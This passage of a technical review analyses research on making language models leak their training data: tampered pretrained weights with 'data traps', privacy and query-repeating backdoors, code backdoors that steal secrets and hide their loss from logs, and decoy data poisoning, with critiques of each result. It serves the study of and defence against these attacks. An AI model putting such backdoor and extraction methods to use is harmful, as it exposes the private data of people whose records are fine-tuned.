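All these counts are for an adversary who knows the words before each secret. Rashid and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that companies send many standard messages, such as "Your verification code is" followed by a number. The assumption is reasonable for automated notices but less so for private correspondence. When they had ChatGPT reword the openings, the attack still recovered secrets, but it recovered fewer as the new wording differed more from the original.

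If thousands of messages share a standard opening such as "Your verification code is", the model may complete it with a genuine code, but the adversary can't tell from the output whose code it is. Canaries avoid this problem because each has its own opening. A secret that comes with a person's name is more useful, but the adversary has to know the name.

The attack recovered more canaries when they were repeated more often in the victims' data, as in Carlini and colleagues' prompting tests, though the effect levelled off at high counts. In the Enron set, 54% of the private passages appeared more than once.

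### Recovery under differential privacy

Rashid and colleagues tested several defences on the Enron emails. In one, each participant trained with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit the influence of any one record. A smaller privacy budget ε means a tighter limit.

| Training | Passages recovered, out of 125 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67 | 62.4 |
| ε = 8 | 46 | 74.8 |
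| ε = 2 | 29 | 87.7 |

Tightening the privacy budget to ε = 2 cut recovery by more than half but raised perplexity by 40%. At ε = 8, the secrets still had higher exposure under the attacks than in the final model of a run with no attack and no defense.

Recovering 29 passages at ε = 2 is surprising. If the guarantee covered all of training, adding one record could multiply the chance of any outcome by at most e², or about 7.4, apart from a small extra allowance. An adversary with a one-in-a-billion chance of guessing a phone number would still have almost no chance. Something must have made these passages easier to recover. Some occurred several times, which weakens the guarantee, and others may have been guessable or already memorized by the pretrained model. The privacy budget may also have applied to each of the 700 training rounds separately instead of to all of them together. The results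 show that adding noise this way reduced the leak, but they are a poor guide to how much protection a guarantee of ε = 2 can provide.

Encrypting the participants' updates hardly helped, and the adversary still recovered 64 passages. Encryption stops the server from reading a victim's weights, but the adversary still receives the shared model. Filtering secrets out of the emails before training reduced recovery to 41 passages without raising perplexity. The filter caught only 47% of the passages, though, and the adversary recovered about 60% of the rest, so filtering gave the missed passages no visible protection.

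## Pretrained models built to store a victim's data

An adversary can publish an altered pretrained model and wait for someone to fine-tune it on private data. The tampering is finished before the victim starts training, whereas in federated learning it happens during training. Feng and Tramèr built pretrained models that copy some of the victim's training inputs into chosen weights during fine-tuning. The adversary can later recover those inputs almost exactly from the weights. The attack exposes only the victim's data, not the model's original training text.

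Their adversary alters the weights once and sees none of the training. The victim adds a new layer that sorts inputs into classes, then trains the whole model for several passes over the data. In the main version of the attack, the adversary then needs access to the final weights, which the victim might, for example, publish. *PreCurious* (2024) and the other 2024 paper called *Privacy Backdoors* describe attacks that need only queries, but those attacks are not guaranteed to recover any record.

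### Storing an input in one unit

Take one unit of the network, with weights w and bias b:

$$h = \text{ReLU}(w \cdot x + b)$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, so the unit is active only when w·x + b is above zero. Let g be the derivative of the training loss L with respect to h. When an input x̂ activates the unit, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_w L = g\,\hat{x}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = g$$

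One step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η then subtracts ηgx̂ from the weights and ηg from the bias. The adversary chose the starting values, so they can work out both changes and divide one by the other:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{w_{\text{old}} - w_{\text{new}}}{b_{\text{old}} - b_{\text{new}}}$$

If the input is (2, −1, 3) and ηg is 0.5, the step subtracts (1, −0.5, 1.5) from the weights and 0.5 from the bias. Dividing the weight change by the bias change recovers the input, and this works for any nonzero ηg.

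In an ordinary model, the same division gives a useless mixture because many inputs activate each unit during training. The adversary therefore sets the bias low enough that few inputs activate the unit. With D training examples and batches of B, the share of inputs that activate it should be above 1/D, so that at least one does, and well below 1/B, so that two rarely do in the same batch. For a dataset of 5,452 questions and batches of 32, the share should be above 0.02% and well below 3%. Feng and Tramèr aimed for 0.1%, or about five questions per unit. When a batch contains one of these questions, the chance that it contains another is about 3%.

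They set these thresholds using the victim's own data, which a real adversary would not have. The acceptable range is wide, so a similar public dataset might work, but their main experiments do not test this.

### Closing the unit after one use

The other four questions would still spoil the record if they activated the unit later. After the first update, the unit's value on a new input x, before ReLU, is

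$$w_{\text{new}}\cdot x + b_{\text{new}} = (w_{\text{old}}\cdot x + b_{\text{old}}) - \eta g\,(\hat{x}\cdot x + 1)$$

If the last term is large and positive for every x, the unit stops activating. Its gradients are then zero, so further training doesn't change the stored record. In the example, the value for the recorded input falls by 0.5 × (14 + 1) = 7.5. For the input (−2, 1, 0), however, x̂·x is −5, so the value rises by 2, which could reactivate the unit.

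With images, the adversary avoids this by scaling all pixel values to between 0 and 1, so x̂·x is never negative. With text, they can add constant features that the unit's starting weights ignore. Adding a constant feature of 3 to every input raises x̂·x by 9, and the value for (−2, 1, 0) then falls by 2.5.

The factor g also has to be large and positive. The adversary makes it large by connecting the unit to the output through a very large weight. When the unit fires, its signal overrides the model's normal prediction and pushes the output towards an essentially random class. If that class is wrong, g is positive and the unit closes. Otherwise, g is negative, and the unit opens further and records a mixture of later inputs. With C classes, the unit closes with probability 1 − 1/C, which is 90% for ten classes and 98% for fifty.

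### Fitting the traps into a transformer

Feng and Tramèr call such a unit a data trap. They first tested 64 traps in a small image network, and most of the recovered pictures were indistinguishable from the originals. Getting the traps to work in transformers was much harder.

A transformer's feed-forward layers process one token at a time, so a simple trap would capture single words from unrelated sentences. To capture a whole sentence, Feng and Tramèr rewired BERT's first attention layer to average all the tokens, so that every token in a sentence carries the same rough identifier. They also gave each position in the sentence its own code. The attack uses 48 traps, one per position, which activate only for a sentence with a suitable identifier, and each trap records the token at its position. The attack uses 256 of the 768 numbers that represent each token in BERT.

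Layer normalisation causes a different problem. It subtracts the average of a token's features and divides by their standard deviation, so the traps' signals and the model's ordinary features disturb each other. The solution is to add a large constant K to one part of the features. If the two parts have m₁ and m₂ features, the standard deviation becomes approximately

$$\sigma \approx \frac{K\sqrt{m_1 m_2}}{m_1 + m_2}$$

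This hardly depends on the input, so later weights can undo the division.

BERT also uses GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU that never switches off completely, so a closed trap keeps absorbing traces of later inputs. Feng and Tramèr scaled up the signals so that GELU behaves almost like ReLU, and they damped weak signals before they could grow.

They did not solve the problem of optimisers. The victim in their experiments used plain gradient descent, but most people fine-tune language models with Adam or AdamW, which combine gradients from many steps. They also turned off dropout, which randomly disables features during training, and replaced one activation function near BERT's output with ReLU. Replacing the function changes the program as well as the weights, so the BERT attack is not purely weight tampering.

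### What the traps recovered

The text experiments used TREC, a set of 5,452 short questions sorted by type. The victim trained for 12 passes, or about 2,000 updates. In one run with 50 question types and 16 families of traps, 13 of the 16 recovered texts contained a complete training question, sometimes followed by stray words. Two more were readable, but so many questions had activated their traps that the source was uncertain. The last mixed several questions together.

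One recovered text begins "what schools in the washington, dc" and continues with grammatical tags, "nn nn vbp nn". The text matches a corrupted entry in the dataset. No model would produce this text by chance, so it must have come from the victim's data.

Sixteen questions are about 0.3% of the dataset. When the adversary also designed the final classification layer, 32 families recovered mostly intact questions, or up to 0.6% of the dataset. An adversary might supply that layer by publishing a finished classifier for the victim to adapt. The number of families must stay small because each trap that fails to close can wreck the model. In their main experiments, Feng and Tramèr used fewer families than classes. They reported only runs in which the model still worked.

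The altered BERT classified 78% of test questions correctly. The loss of accuracy is clearer in the image experiments, where an unaltered vision transformer reached 95.0% on a set of 101 object types. Removing features and layers to make room for the traps reduced this to 91.3%, and adding the traps reduced it further to 82.6%. Feng and Tramèr suggest that starting from a larger model could hide this loss, but they did not try it. The recovered pictures were small and grey but recognisable.

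The adversary has little control over which records the traps catch. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) argues that traps made only of weights struggle to capture rare random strings such as passwords, and puts the attack in the model's program code instead. The division works as well for a password as for any other text, but a handful of traps will probably miss the one record in thousands that contains the password. Choosing a trap's weights to resemble the wanted data helps somewhat, and with images this caught pictures with similar backgrounds.

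### Reading the record through queries

An adversary without the final weights can sometimes infer them from the model's answers. The trap feeds the output through a very large weight, so the output bends sharply at the point where the trap switches on. The adversary sends inputs that are zero except for one coordinate, c, and looks for the bend, which is at

$$c_i = -\frac{b_{\text{new}}}{w_{\text{new},i}}$$

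If the recorded update is much larger than the trap's original weights, w_new/b_new is close to x̂, and coordinate i of the record is roughly −1/c_i. For example, a pixel value of 0.5 produces a bend near c = −2.

Feng and Tramèr recovered an image this way from the small network with fewer than 10,000 queries, but did not do so with a transformer. The method also needs inputs with arbitrary numerical values, including negative ones, which a text-only service would not accept.

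### Leakage under differentially private training

A victim could fine-tune with DP-SGD, the standard algorithm for differentially private training. It limits each example's gradient to a maximum length S and adds random noise at every step. Its privacy budget ε is calculated for the worst case, in which only one example affects a certain weight and the adversary sees every noisy step. Many researchers thought this assumption was too pessimistic for an adversary who sees only the final model, and some deployments accepted values of ε above 8.

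Feng and Tramèr brought about much of this worst case through the starting weights. They set up a unit that only one target record activates, with a signal so strong that almost all of the record's gradient goes to that unit's weights. Unlike a data trap, this unit should fire every time the target appears. Let Δ be the total change along the direction of the target's gradient, measured before scaling by the learning rate and batch size. After T steps with noise level s,

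$$\Delta \sim \begin{cases} \mathcal{N}(jS,\; Ts^2S^2) & \text{if the target is in the data} \\ \mathcal{N}(0,\; Ts^2S^2) & \text{if it is not} \end{cases}$$

where j is the number of batches that include the target. The adversary can estimate Δ by querying the model on the target before and after fine-tuning. For any cutoff t, the leakage is at least

$$\tilde{\varepsilon} = \log\frac{P(\Delta \ge t \mid \text{in}) - \delta}{P(\Delta \ge t \mid \text{out})}$$

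where δ is the guarantee's small extra allowance. The adversary picks the cutoff that makes this largest.

At ε = 8, the experiment ran for about 15,600 steps and used the target about 156 times. With S and s both equal to 1, the target shifts Δ by 156 on average, while the noise has a standard deviation of about 125. An adversary who guesses that the target was in the data whenever Δ exceeds half that shift would be right about 73% of the time. The leakage is worst in the rare runs where Δ is so high that the target was almost certainly in the data.

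The calculated leakage was 64% of the guaranteed limit at ε = 1, and 72% or 73% at 3, 5 and 8. Feng and Tramèr call this nearly tight, which is fair for ε but less so for the probabilities it limits. An ε of 8 lets one record multiply the probability of an outcome by up to about 3,000, while 72% of that ε corresponds to a factor of about 320. They computed the leakage from the two distributions above, assuming that the target's gradient goes entirely to the chosen weights, rather than counting successes over many training runs. The models were small image classifiers with most layers frozen.

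The result concerns membership inference, so the adversary recovers no text. But it shows that a loose privacy budget offers much less protection when the pretrained model comes from an untrusted source. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) notes that audits of the final model alone typically rely on artificial datasets that can ruin the model or may not reflect real threats. Feng and Tramèr instead used an ordinary dataset and artificial starting weights, which a real adversary could supply.

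Hiding the intermediate steps may still help when the starting weights are trustworthy. According to *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (2024), proofs of this benefit cover only convex problems, so they don't apply to deep neural networks. Any proof for neural networks would have to rule out starting weights like Feng and Tramèr's.

### Adapters and larger models

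No one appears to have published a replication of the full attack on a large language model that a victim fine-tunes alone. The closest extensions again use federated learning, with the adversary running the server.

In *From Efficiency to Leakage*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the same division on language models with up to 8 billion weights. They hide the storage units in an adapter next to the model's embedding layer, which turns tokens into numbers. Each unit takes in a compressed version of a whole text, so the adversary does not need a family of traps. Each unit also has an upper limit as well as a lower one, so it fires only for texts whose score falls in a narrow interval. The adversary chooses the intervals using public data similar to the victim's, so that each text should activate only one unit. The upper limit requires a new activation function, so the attack changes the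 program as well as the weights.

In the main tests, the victim trained on 800 texts in a single pass of 16 steps, and the adapter had 2,000 units. The abstract reports recovery of 59% to 79% of the texts, though the detailed results go as low as 53%. Rates in this range are about what chance would produce. If texts fall into 2,000 equally likely intervals at random, the probability that a given text has one to itself is

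$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{2000}\right)^{799} \approx 0.67$$

Raising this to 90% would take about 7,600 units.

The optimiser had a large effect on the quality of the recovered text. On a scale where 1 is identical, average similarity in meaning to the original was 0.95 or higher with plain gradient descent, but ranged from 0.52 to 0.93 with AdamW. When a unit receives only one gradient, AdamW moves each weight up or down by roughly the same amount, so the input (2, −1, 3) comes back as roughly (1, −1, 1). This is often enough to identify a similar word but not the exact one. For example, one recovered passage about Beyoncé reads "announced several hiatus beside hers music career". A recovered account number could have important digits wrong and still score well on similarity.

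Shi and colleagues keep the adapter from affecting the model by giving its output the same value v for every feature, which layer normalisation then subtracts. Adding the adapter changed GPT-2's accuracy on news classification by about one percentage point or less. But exact cancellation would also disable the attack, because if v has no effect on the loss, its gradient is zero, and so is the gradient that reaches the storage units. The recovery of texts must therefore depend on the cancellation being inexact, for example because of rounding errors. Llama and Qwen models use a normalisation that does not subtract the average, so v would not cancel, and the GPT-2 test is weak evidence that the adapter goes unnoticed in them.

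The attack still worked when the victim trained the rest of the model with LoRA adapters, but the storage units could not be LoRA adapters, because their compressed form loses too much detail. Feng and Tramèr's design does not work with LoRA either, because LoRA matrices usually have no ReLU or similar function after them to select a single input. Sami, Sen and Güler (2026) get around this in *MineGrad* by altering the position codes so that one token dominates each column of a LoRA gradient. A rank-4 LoRA adapter reveals four tokens per layer, so four layers reveal a 16-token text.

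Recovery was almost perfect for single texts of that length on three of four models. With batches of 64 texts, recovery fell to 42–52% of tokens. But this adversary reads the gradient immediately and does not try to keep the model useful, so the experiment does not show that LoRA weights can hold a record through a long fine-tuning run.

### Finding the traps

Traps built by hand leave traces in the weights. Feng and Tramèr's BERT has attention layers with blocks of weights set to zero, which anyone inspecting the file could notice. Shi and colleagues start all their storage units with identical weights, and acknowledge that a defender could search for these repeated rows and for unusual biases.

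In *TriShield*, Wei (2026) tested such a search and found every planted unit in two models. The evidence is weak because the planted rows had nearly the same number in every position, which makes them easier to spot than the copied random rows that Shi and colleagues describe. Many of the paper's larger results are also projections rather than measurements. One variant of the attack evaded the search completely and, when no other defence was used, recovered all its targets.

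In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on statistics of adapter weights. It separated poisoned from harmless adapters with 100% accuracy on three model families, without running the models. The poisoned adapters were ones that make a model misbehave when a hidden trigger appears. Adapters that store data need no trigger and may have different weight statistics, so the detector would need a separate test on them.

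## Pretrained models prepared to memorise more during fine-tuning

Data traps need a very unusual arrangement of weights and can damage the model. An adversary can also use more ordinary training to make a pretrained model leak more once a victim fine-tunes it. The prepared model works about as well as the original, and the adversary later only needs to query the fine-tuned model. Most methods of this kind improve membership inference. A few recover text that the adversary does not have, and the most successful one recovered about three quarters of a victim's training prompts.

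### Changing the loss on suspected records

In the second 2024 paper called *Privacy Backdoors*, Wen, Marchyok and colleagues assume an adversary who holds certain texts and wants to know whether a victim will train on them. Before releasing the model, the adversary trains it on these targets, D_T, together with general text, D_A, that keeps it working normally. If L is the average loss on a set of texts, the adversary minimises

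$$\alpha\,L(D_A) + (1-\alpha)\,L(D_T)$$

with α set to 0.75. The model therefore memorises every target before the victim downloads it. If the victim's data include a target, fine-tuning refreshes the memory. If they don't, the model gradually forgets the target and its loss rises. The adversary later measures this difference through the probabilities that the victim's service returns.

For CLIP, a model that matches images with text, Wen and colleagues did the opposite and raised the loss on the targets, so that the victim's training would sharply lower the loss on any targets in the training data. This worked much less well on language models, perhaps because it is hard to raise their loss enough.

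The experiment used GPT-Neo 125M, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text mixed with 1,000 records of personal details, each repeated ten times. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the test identified 4.9% of the true members when the victim started from an untampered model and 87.4% when the victim started from the prepared one. The loss on ordinary text after fine-tuning was the same in both cases. When the victim trained only a LoRA adapter, the rise was smaller, from 2.0% to 32.6%.

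The adversary already had the targets, so these results do not show text recovery. A prepared model might even output a target that the victim never used. But the preparation also affected records that the adversary had not trained on. The detection rate for other records from the same collection was 66.4%, so the model had apparently become more sensitive to this kind of record.

### Using up the general learning first

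*PreCurious* requires only other text of the same kind as the victim's data, not a list of suspected records. Early in fine-tuning, a model mostly learns the style and vocabulary of a field, and in later passes over the data it mostly memorises individual records. The adversary completes the early stage before releasing the model, for example by fine-tuning GPT-2 on medical abstracts, so more of the victim's training goes into memorising records.

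This works if the victim trains for a fixed number of passes. A victim who stops at a chosen level of performance would reach it sooner from a better starting model, so the model would see each record fewer times. For that case, the researchers made the starting model worse by shrinking some of its attention weights to a tenth of their size. The victim then needs more passes to reach the same level.

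After fine-tuning, the adversary compares the victim's model θ with a reference model, usually the one the adversary released, and flags a text x as a member if

$$L_\theta(x) - L_{\text{ref}}(x) < \gamma$$

for some cutoff γ. The table shows the share of true members found at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. The untampered baseline is a fair one, since its adversary also had a reference model trained on the same extra text. "Added layers" means that the victim trained only small layers inserted into the model.

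| Victim's data | Added layers, untampered start | Added layers, prepared start | All weights, untampered start | All weights, prepared start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed medical papers | 0.52% | 68.33% | 73.04% | 99.95% |
| Enron emails | 0.30% | 2.40% | 1.35% | 1.95% |
| *Wall Street Journal* articles | 2.58% | 92.84% | 64.18% | 99.43% |

Training only a few weights normally gives the victim some protection, but on two of the three datasets, preparing the pretrained model removed most of it. Preparing the model helped the attacker much less when the victim trained all the weights, because the untampered model then already revealed most of the members.

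The Enron result is based on very few records. Its percentages are all multiples of 1/668, so the rise from 0.30% to 2.40% appears to be from 2 emails to 16. With so few records, a false-positive rate of 0.01% allows no false alarms, and the cutoff depends on whichever non-member looks most like a member. The AUC, which is less sensitive to a single record, rose with added layers from 0.81 to 0.93 on Enron and from 0.75 to 0.996 on PubMed.

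The victim has little reason to complain about such a model, because its perplexity on PubMed after fine-tuning was 15.9, lower than the 18.7 reached from an untampered model. A suspicious victim could still compare the download with the original, so the researchers also tried restoring the original output layer. On PubMed this reduced detection to 0.57% with added layers, almost no gain over an untampered model. With LoRA, though, it raised detection from 22% to 69%, which is hard to explain and suggests that the results vary a good deal between runs.

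The evidence that *PreCurious* helps recover text is much weaker. In one test, the researchers counted how often runs of two tokens from Enron emails, or ten tokens from newspaper articles, appeared in the model's output. Runs that short often match by chance. In another, they measured the exposure of phone numbers and email addresses after the victim had trained with very strict differential privacy (ε = 0.05). Three email addresses passed the exposure threshold with the prepared model and none did with the untampered one.

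Exposure only measures how a secret ranks against other candidates, and this adversary had a copy of the victim's records with the secrets masked. If the differential privacy guarantee holds, a privacy budget of 0.05 means that one record can change the probability of any outcome by only about 5%. The three addresses were therefore probably repeated in the data or predictable from the surrounding text, which the adversary had in the masked copy.

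### Unlearning the wrong endings

Rashid, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Forget to Flourish*, counted recovered records directly. Their adversary knows the first fifth of each record before releasing the model and wants the rest. The adversary attaches a wrong ending of 15 to 20 tokens to each opening, then trains the model by gradient ascent to make these endings less likely. To keep the model usable, the loss on a sample of ordinary text must stay under a limit ε:

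$$\max_\theta\; L_\theta(D_{\text{wrong}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_\theta(D_{\text{plain}}) \le \varepsilon$$

The idea comes from data augmentation, which means training a model on slightly altered copies of its data to stop it from overfitting. Rashid and colleagues reasoned that unlearning altered copies should instead increase overfitting. The method may also work by making wrong endings less likely. Suppose that after fine-tuning, a model would give the true ending a probability of 0.30 and the most likely wrong ending 0.40. Suppressing the wrong ending before fine-tuning would make the true one the most likely. This explanation fits the finding that endings written by the model itself worked better than strings of random words.

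The victim then fine-tuned the model, and the adversary prompted it with each known opening. The table shows how many of 500 records the model completed correctly, using the endings written by the model.

| Model and fine-tuning | News, untampered start | News, prepared start | Personal data, untampered start | Personal data, prepared start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, all weights | 93 | 177 | 8 | 32 |
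| GPT-Neo 1.3B, all weights | 79 | 120 | 42 | 103 |
| Llama 2 7B, LoRA | 6 | 18 | 0 | 5 |
| Llama 2 7B, LoRA on 4-bit weights | 5 | 17 | 0 | 0 |

This is amplification in the strict sense, because the prompts and decoding were the same for both models. The gains are moderate, and with LoRA the attack still extracted very little personal data. Repetition in the victim's data had a larger effect. The prepared Llama model completed 107 personal records when each occurred three times instead of once, and 430 when each occurred 15 times. The attack took only the most likely output for each opening, so the results don't show how many more records repeated sampling would have extracted from the untampered model.

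For membership inference, Rashid and colleagues prepared the model differently. The adversary has the whole candidate text and makes the model unlearn versions of it with some characters or words changed. At a false-positive rate of 1%, detection of personal records in Llama 2 rose from 19.2% to as much as 61.6%. Detection improved more than the rise in recovered records might suggest.

### A backdoor that repeats the victim's prompts

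Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) showed in *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* that an adversary who knows nothing about the victim's records can still recover many of them. Their adversary provides an open model. A company fine-tunes the model on query-response pairs and offers it as a chatbot, which the adversary can use like any other customer.

The attack recovers queries but not responses. A query is the user's half of a training pair, such as an instruction, a question or a maths problem. Zhang and colleagues argue that queries are the more valuable half, since anyone with a good question can ask a strong model to answer it. Real queries may also contain private details, but these experiments used public datasets, one of general instructions (Dolly) and one weighted towards finance.

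Before release, the provider trains the model on 5,000 ordinary pairs and about 4,800 extra examples. Most of the extra examples pair a special instruction naming an opening word, such as "What", with a query from the provider's own training data that begins with that word. In the rest, no query in that data begins with the named word, and the correct answer is a fixed apology. This teaches the model the general task of repeating queries it was trained on. After the victim's fine-tuning, the model responds to the same instruction mostly with the victim's queries, even though over 99% of them were absent from the provider's data.

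A variant adds reinforcement learning. If r is the model's output, x the training query with the longest matching opening, and p the part they share, the reward is

$$\text{reward}(r) = \frac{2|p|}{|x|+|r|}$$

A 20-token output that matches the first ten tokens of a 20-token query earns 0.5. This helped on some models but did slightly worse than the simpler training on others.

The attack depends on fine-tuning software computing the loss on the whole conversation. Several popular tools do this by default, including the version of Hugging Face's TRL library that Zhang and colleagues used. The model therefore learns to predict the queries as well as the responses, and it memorises many of the queries with or without a backdoor. An ordinary customer has trouble extracting them because a chatbot writes only the assistant's half of a conversation.

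The backdoor gets around this by making the assistant write like a user. Zhang and colleagues compared what the model wrote after "Please" in each role. They used KL divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The divergence was 0.61 without the backdoor and 0.11 with it.

This suggests that the backdoor mainly improves access to queries the model has memorised anyway, much as fine-tuning gave access to novels that alignment had hidden. An adversary who obtained the victim's weights could put the model in the user's role and sample queries without any backdoor, so the tampering might add little in that case.

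### Known and unknown opening words

In the practical setting, the adversary doesn't know how the victim's queries begin. The adversary tries common opening words from public datasets and drops the ones that seem wrong. If u is the share of outputs that are apologies and m is the share taken up by the most frequent output, the score of a word is

$$0.6\,(1-u) + 0.4\,m$$

The adversary keeps words that score above 0.6. For example, a word that draws apologies 10% of the time and has one output that makes up 20% of the total scores 0.62, so the adversary keeps it. A word that draws apologies at least 40% of the time cannot score above 0.6.

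The adversary then collects 2,000 outputs for each remaining word. The best run recovered 76.3% of the victim's 5,000 queries word for word. In many of the tests, fifty candidate words, or at most 100,000 outputs, were enough to recover over half the queries.

The setting is slightly easier than a real attack, because Zhang and colleagues took some of the opening words from Dolly itself. The effect is probably modest, since the 30 most common opening words in the other two public datasets already cover 63.6% of the Dolly queries and 44.3% of the finance queries.

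In the ideal setting, the adversary knows every opening word and how many queries begin with it. With 200 outputs for every query, or a million in total, the attack recovered 94.9% of the queries from Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model tested. This result is close to an upper limit and is weak evidence of what an outsider could achieve.

The gain from tampering is easiest to judge on Qwen2.5-7B, for which the paper gives exact figures from both starting models on Dolly. Extraction recovered 39.6% of the queries from the backdoored model. The same instruction recovered 9.1% from a model without the backdoor according to one of the paper's tables, and 5.0% according to another. The backdoor therefore raised recovery four- to eightfold, but the instruction was designed for the backdoored model, and a prompt designed for the untampered model might narrow the gap.

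Some of the recovered queries could be lucky guesses, because many questions are short and ordinary. Zhang and colleagues could have measured this by testing a backdoored model that had never seen the victim's data, but they report no such test. They did follow one model through ten passes of the victim's training, scoring each output with the reward formula, where 100% means an exact copy. The average was 10.5% after one pass, 44.2% after five and 62.9% after ten. Guessing alone would not improve so much as the model saw the same records again, so most of the recovery must come from memory. A victim who trains for only one or two passes would apparently leak much less.

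The adversary also has to tell real queries from invented ones. When given the correct opening words, the backdoored models produced individual outputs with average scores between about 20% and 50%, so much of what they wrote was wrong. Memorised queries tend to come up more than once, so repetition suggests that a query is genuine but does not prove it.

### What protects the queries

After fine-tuning the downloaded model, a victim might look for the backdoor by asking the model to repeat its training queries. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with a differently worded request.

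| Instruction used in the backdoor training | Instruction used in the test | Queries recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | Differently worded request | 4.6% |
| Plain English | The same instruction | 39.6% |
| Plain English | Differently worded request | 26.7% |
| Meaningless letters | The same instruction | 35.9% |
| Meaningless letters | Differently worded request | 6.2% |

The check would probably catch a provider who used plain English, but not one who used meaningless letters. Using meaningless letters lowers recovery by only a few percentage points. General tests of ability would not expose the backdoor either, since the prepared models scored about the same as untampered ones on general knowledge and slightly better on following instructions.

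Differential privacy stopped the attack but made the model much less accurate. On a Llama 3.1 8B model fine-tuned on maths problems, the average match fell from 50.9% to 1.3% or less at every privacy budget from ε = 4 to ε = 100, while accuracy on maths problems fell from 14.0% to between 1.2% and 4.6%. Training with LoRA hardly protected the queries, whereas Rashid and colleagues found a large reduction with their method. Rounding the fine-tuned model to eight bits did not help either.

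Zhang and colleagues conclude that no defence they tried was satisfactory. To show that the attack depends on memorised queries, they also ran it on a victim who computed the loss only on the responses. The average match fell from 29.8% to 5.2%, lower than the 13.4% for an untampered model trained in the usual way. Computing the loss this way looks like the best defence in the paper, and it requires only a change of setting. They did not report how it affected the model's usefulness, though a chatbot does not need to predict queries. It would not protect the responses, which this attack does not target.

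### Rare secrets and altered program code

An attack that recovers most of a set of ordinary questions may still fail to recover an access key that appears only once. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* describes an attack that targets such secrets by changing the code that comes with a model. Many open models require users to run code supplied by the publisher, so the altered code runs even when a victim trains the model offline.

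The altered code searches the tokens for patterns that suggest a password, phone number or access key. For each one it finds, it creates an extra training example that links the secret to a numbered request, and repeats the example until the model has memorised it. It also hides the extra loss from the victim's training log. After the victim deploys the model, the adversary sends the numbered requests. Each answer includes a check code computed from the secret, so the adversary can tell genuine secrets from invented ones, which is not possible with the opening-word backdoor.

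On Llama 3.2 3B, the attack recovered between 98% and 100% of invented secrets in each of three datasets, which contained roughly 170, 400 and 850 secrets. Without the repeated training on each secret, recovery in one test fell from 99.75% to zero. The researchers report 0% recovery for Zhang and colleagues' backdoor on the same secrets. This comparison may be unfair, because their scoring rule requires a correct check code as well as the correct secret, and that backdoor produces no check codes. Even with a fairer rule, a method for repeating whole queries would plausibly do badly on long emails and medical questions that contain a random string.

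The results are also incomplete. The paper says that the attack works on three other models, but the table has placeholders instead of their results. The abstract lists differential privacy among the defences that the attack bypasses, but in the experiment, differential privacy at ε = 5 reduced recovery to zero. The attack also relies on code that runs during training, so it is a different threat from weight tampering. A victim who loads the same weights with trusted code is safe from it.

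### Poisoning the data instead of the weights

An adversary can also make a model leak more by adding examples to the victim's training data, without touching the weights. Tramèr and colleagues did this in *Truth Serum* (2022). According to Wen and colleagues, the adversary inserts mislabelled examples aimed at particular records, which makes it easier to tell whether those records were in the training data. Wen and colleagues consider this attack to rest on a stronger assumption than one where the victim downloads a poisoned model, because developers usually check their fine-tuning data and may remove mislabelled examples.

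Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, aim to recover a secret that the adversary has never seen. The adversary knows the sentence around it, such as "SSN number for Alice is", and creates about a hundred decoys with the same sentence and wrong numbers. In the simpler version, the adversary also controls the training objective, so that training lowers the loss on the real data and raises it on the decoys:

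$$L_{\text{total}} = \sum_{\text{data}} L - \alpha \sum_{\text{decoys}} L$$

The version that uses only data has to achieve this with a normal objective. The adversary puts a string of tokens in front of each decoy, chosen with the help of a similar model. The string makes an ordinary training step on the decoy change the weights in roughly the direction that would raise the loss on the decoy without the string. If g is the usual gradient for the decoy and g′ the gradient with the string in front, the search minimises

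$$1 - \cos(g',\, -g)$$

A hundred decoys are a tiny share of the billion possible nine-digit numbers, so lowering their probability cannot by itself make the true number likely. Presumably the model learns that numbers in this position are unlikely in general, and the true number then stands out because the victim's data keep reinforcing it.

Al Mamun and colleagues tested the data-only version with 100 invented secrets in nine language models, each trained for 20 passes. Before poisoning, at most 1% of the secrets had a probability above 50%. Afterwards, 54% to 76% did in the six smaller models and 98% to 100% did in the three Llama models. Greedy decoding would recover these secrets, because a string can have a probability above 50% only if each of its tokens does. Between 92% and 100% of the secrets passed a 10% threshold, but this is weaker evidence of text recovery. Ten samples would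 include a secret with a 10% probability about 65% of the time, but the adversary would not know which sample was right.

In a test on one secret, 100 decoys worked better than 500 or 1,000, and 50 had little effect. In the formal description, the decoys differ from the secret in only a few digits, so an adversary could not choose them without knowing the secret. The attack is realistic only if the decoys are random numbers, as in the worked example.

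The researchers also tried the simpler version in federated learning, where it amounts to weight tampering. When one participant in ten was malicious, the share of secrets above 50% rose from 0–7% to 83–100%, depending on the model. Data poisoning recovered about as much from the Llama models and less from the smaller ones, so the adversary does not always need to influence the weights directly.

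Al Mamun and colleagues say a further attack bypasses differential privacy. It ranks candidate secrets by how sharply the loss rises when a few digits change, so it needs access to the loss and produces a ranking rather than text. The true secret ranked first only at noise levels where their table lists ε as infinite, meaning there was no privacy guarantee. At ε = 10, the secret was among the top 100 candidates but not the top 50, and the model never produced it directly.

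## Bit flips in the memory that holds the weights

An adversary who can flip bits in the memory that holds a running model's weights can change the weights without any training. Researchers have flipped a few bits to wreck a language model, stop it from ending its answers, or make it give false answers they chose. No published experiment appears to have measured how much training data a model reveals before and after bit flips, so any claim that flips increase extraction is an inference from these other effects.

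### What one flip does to a weight

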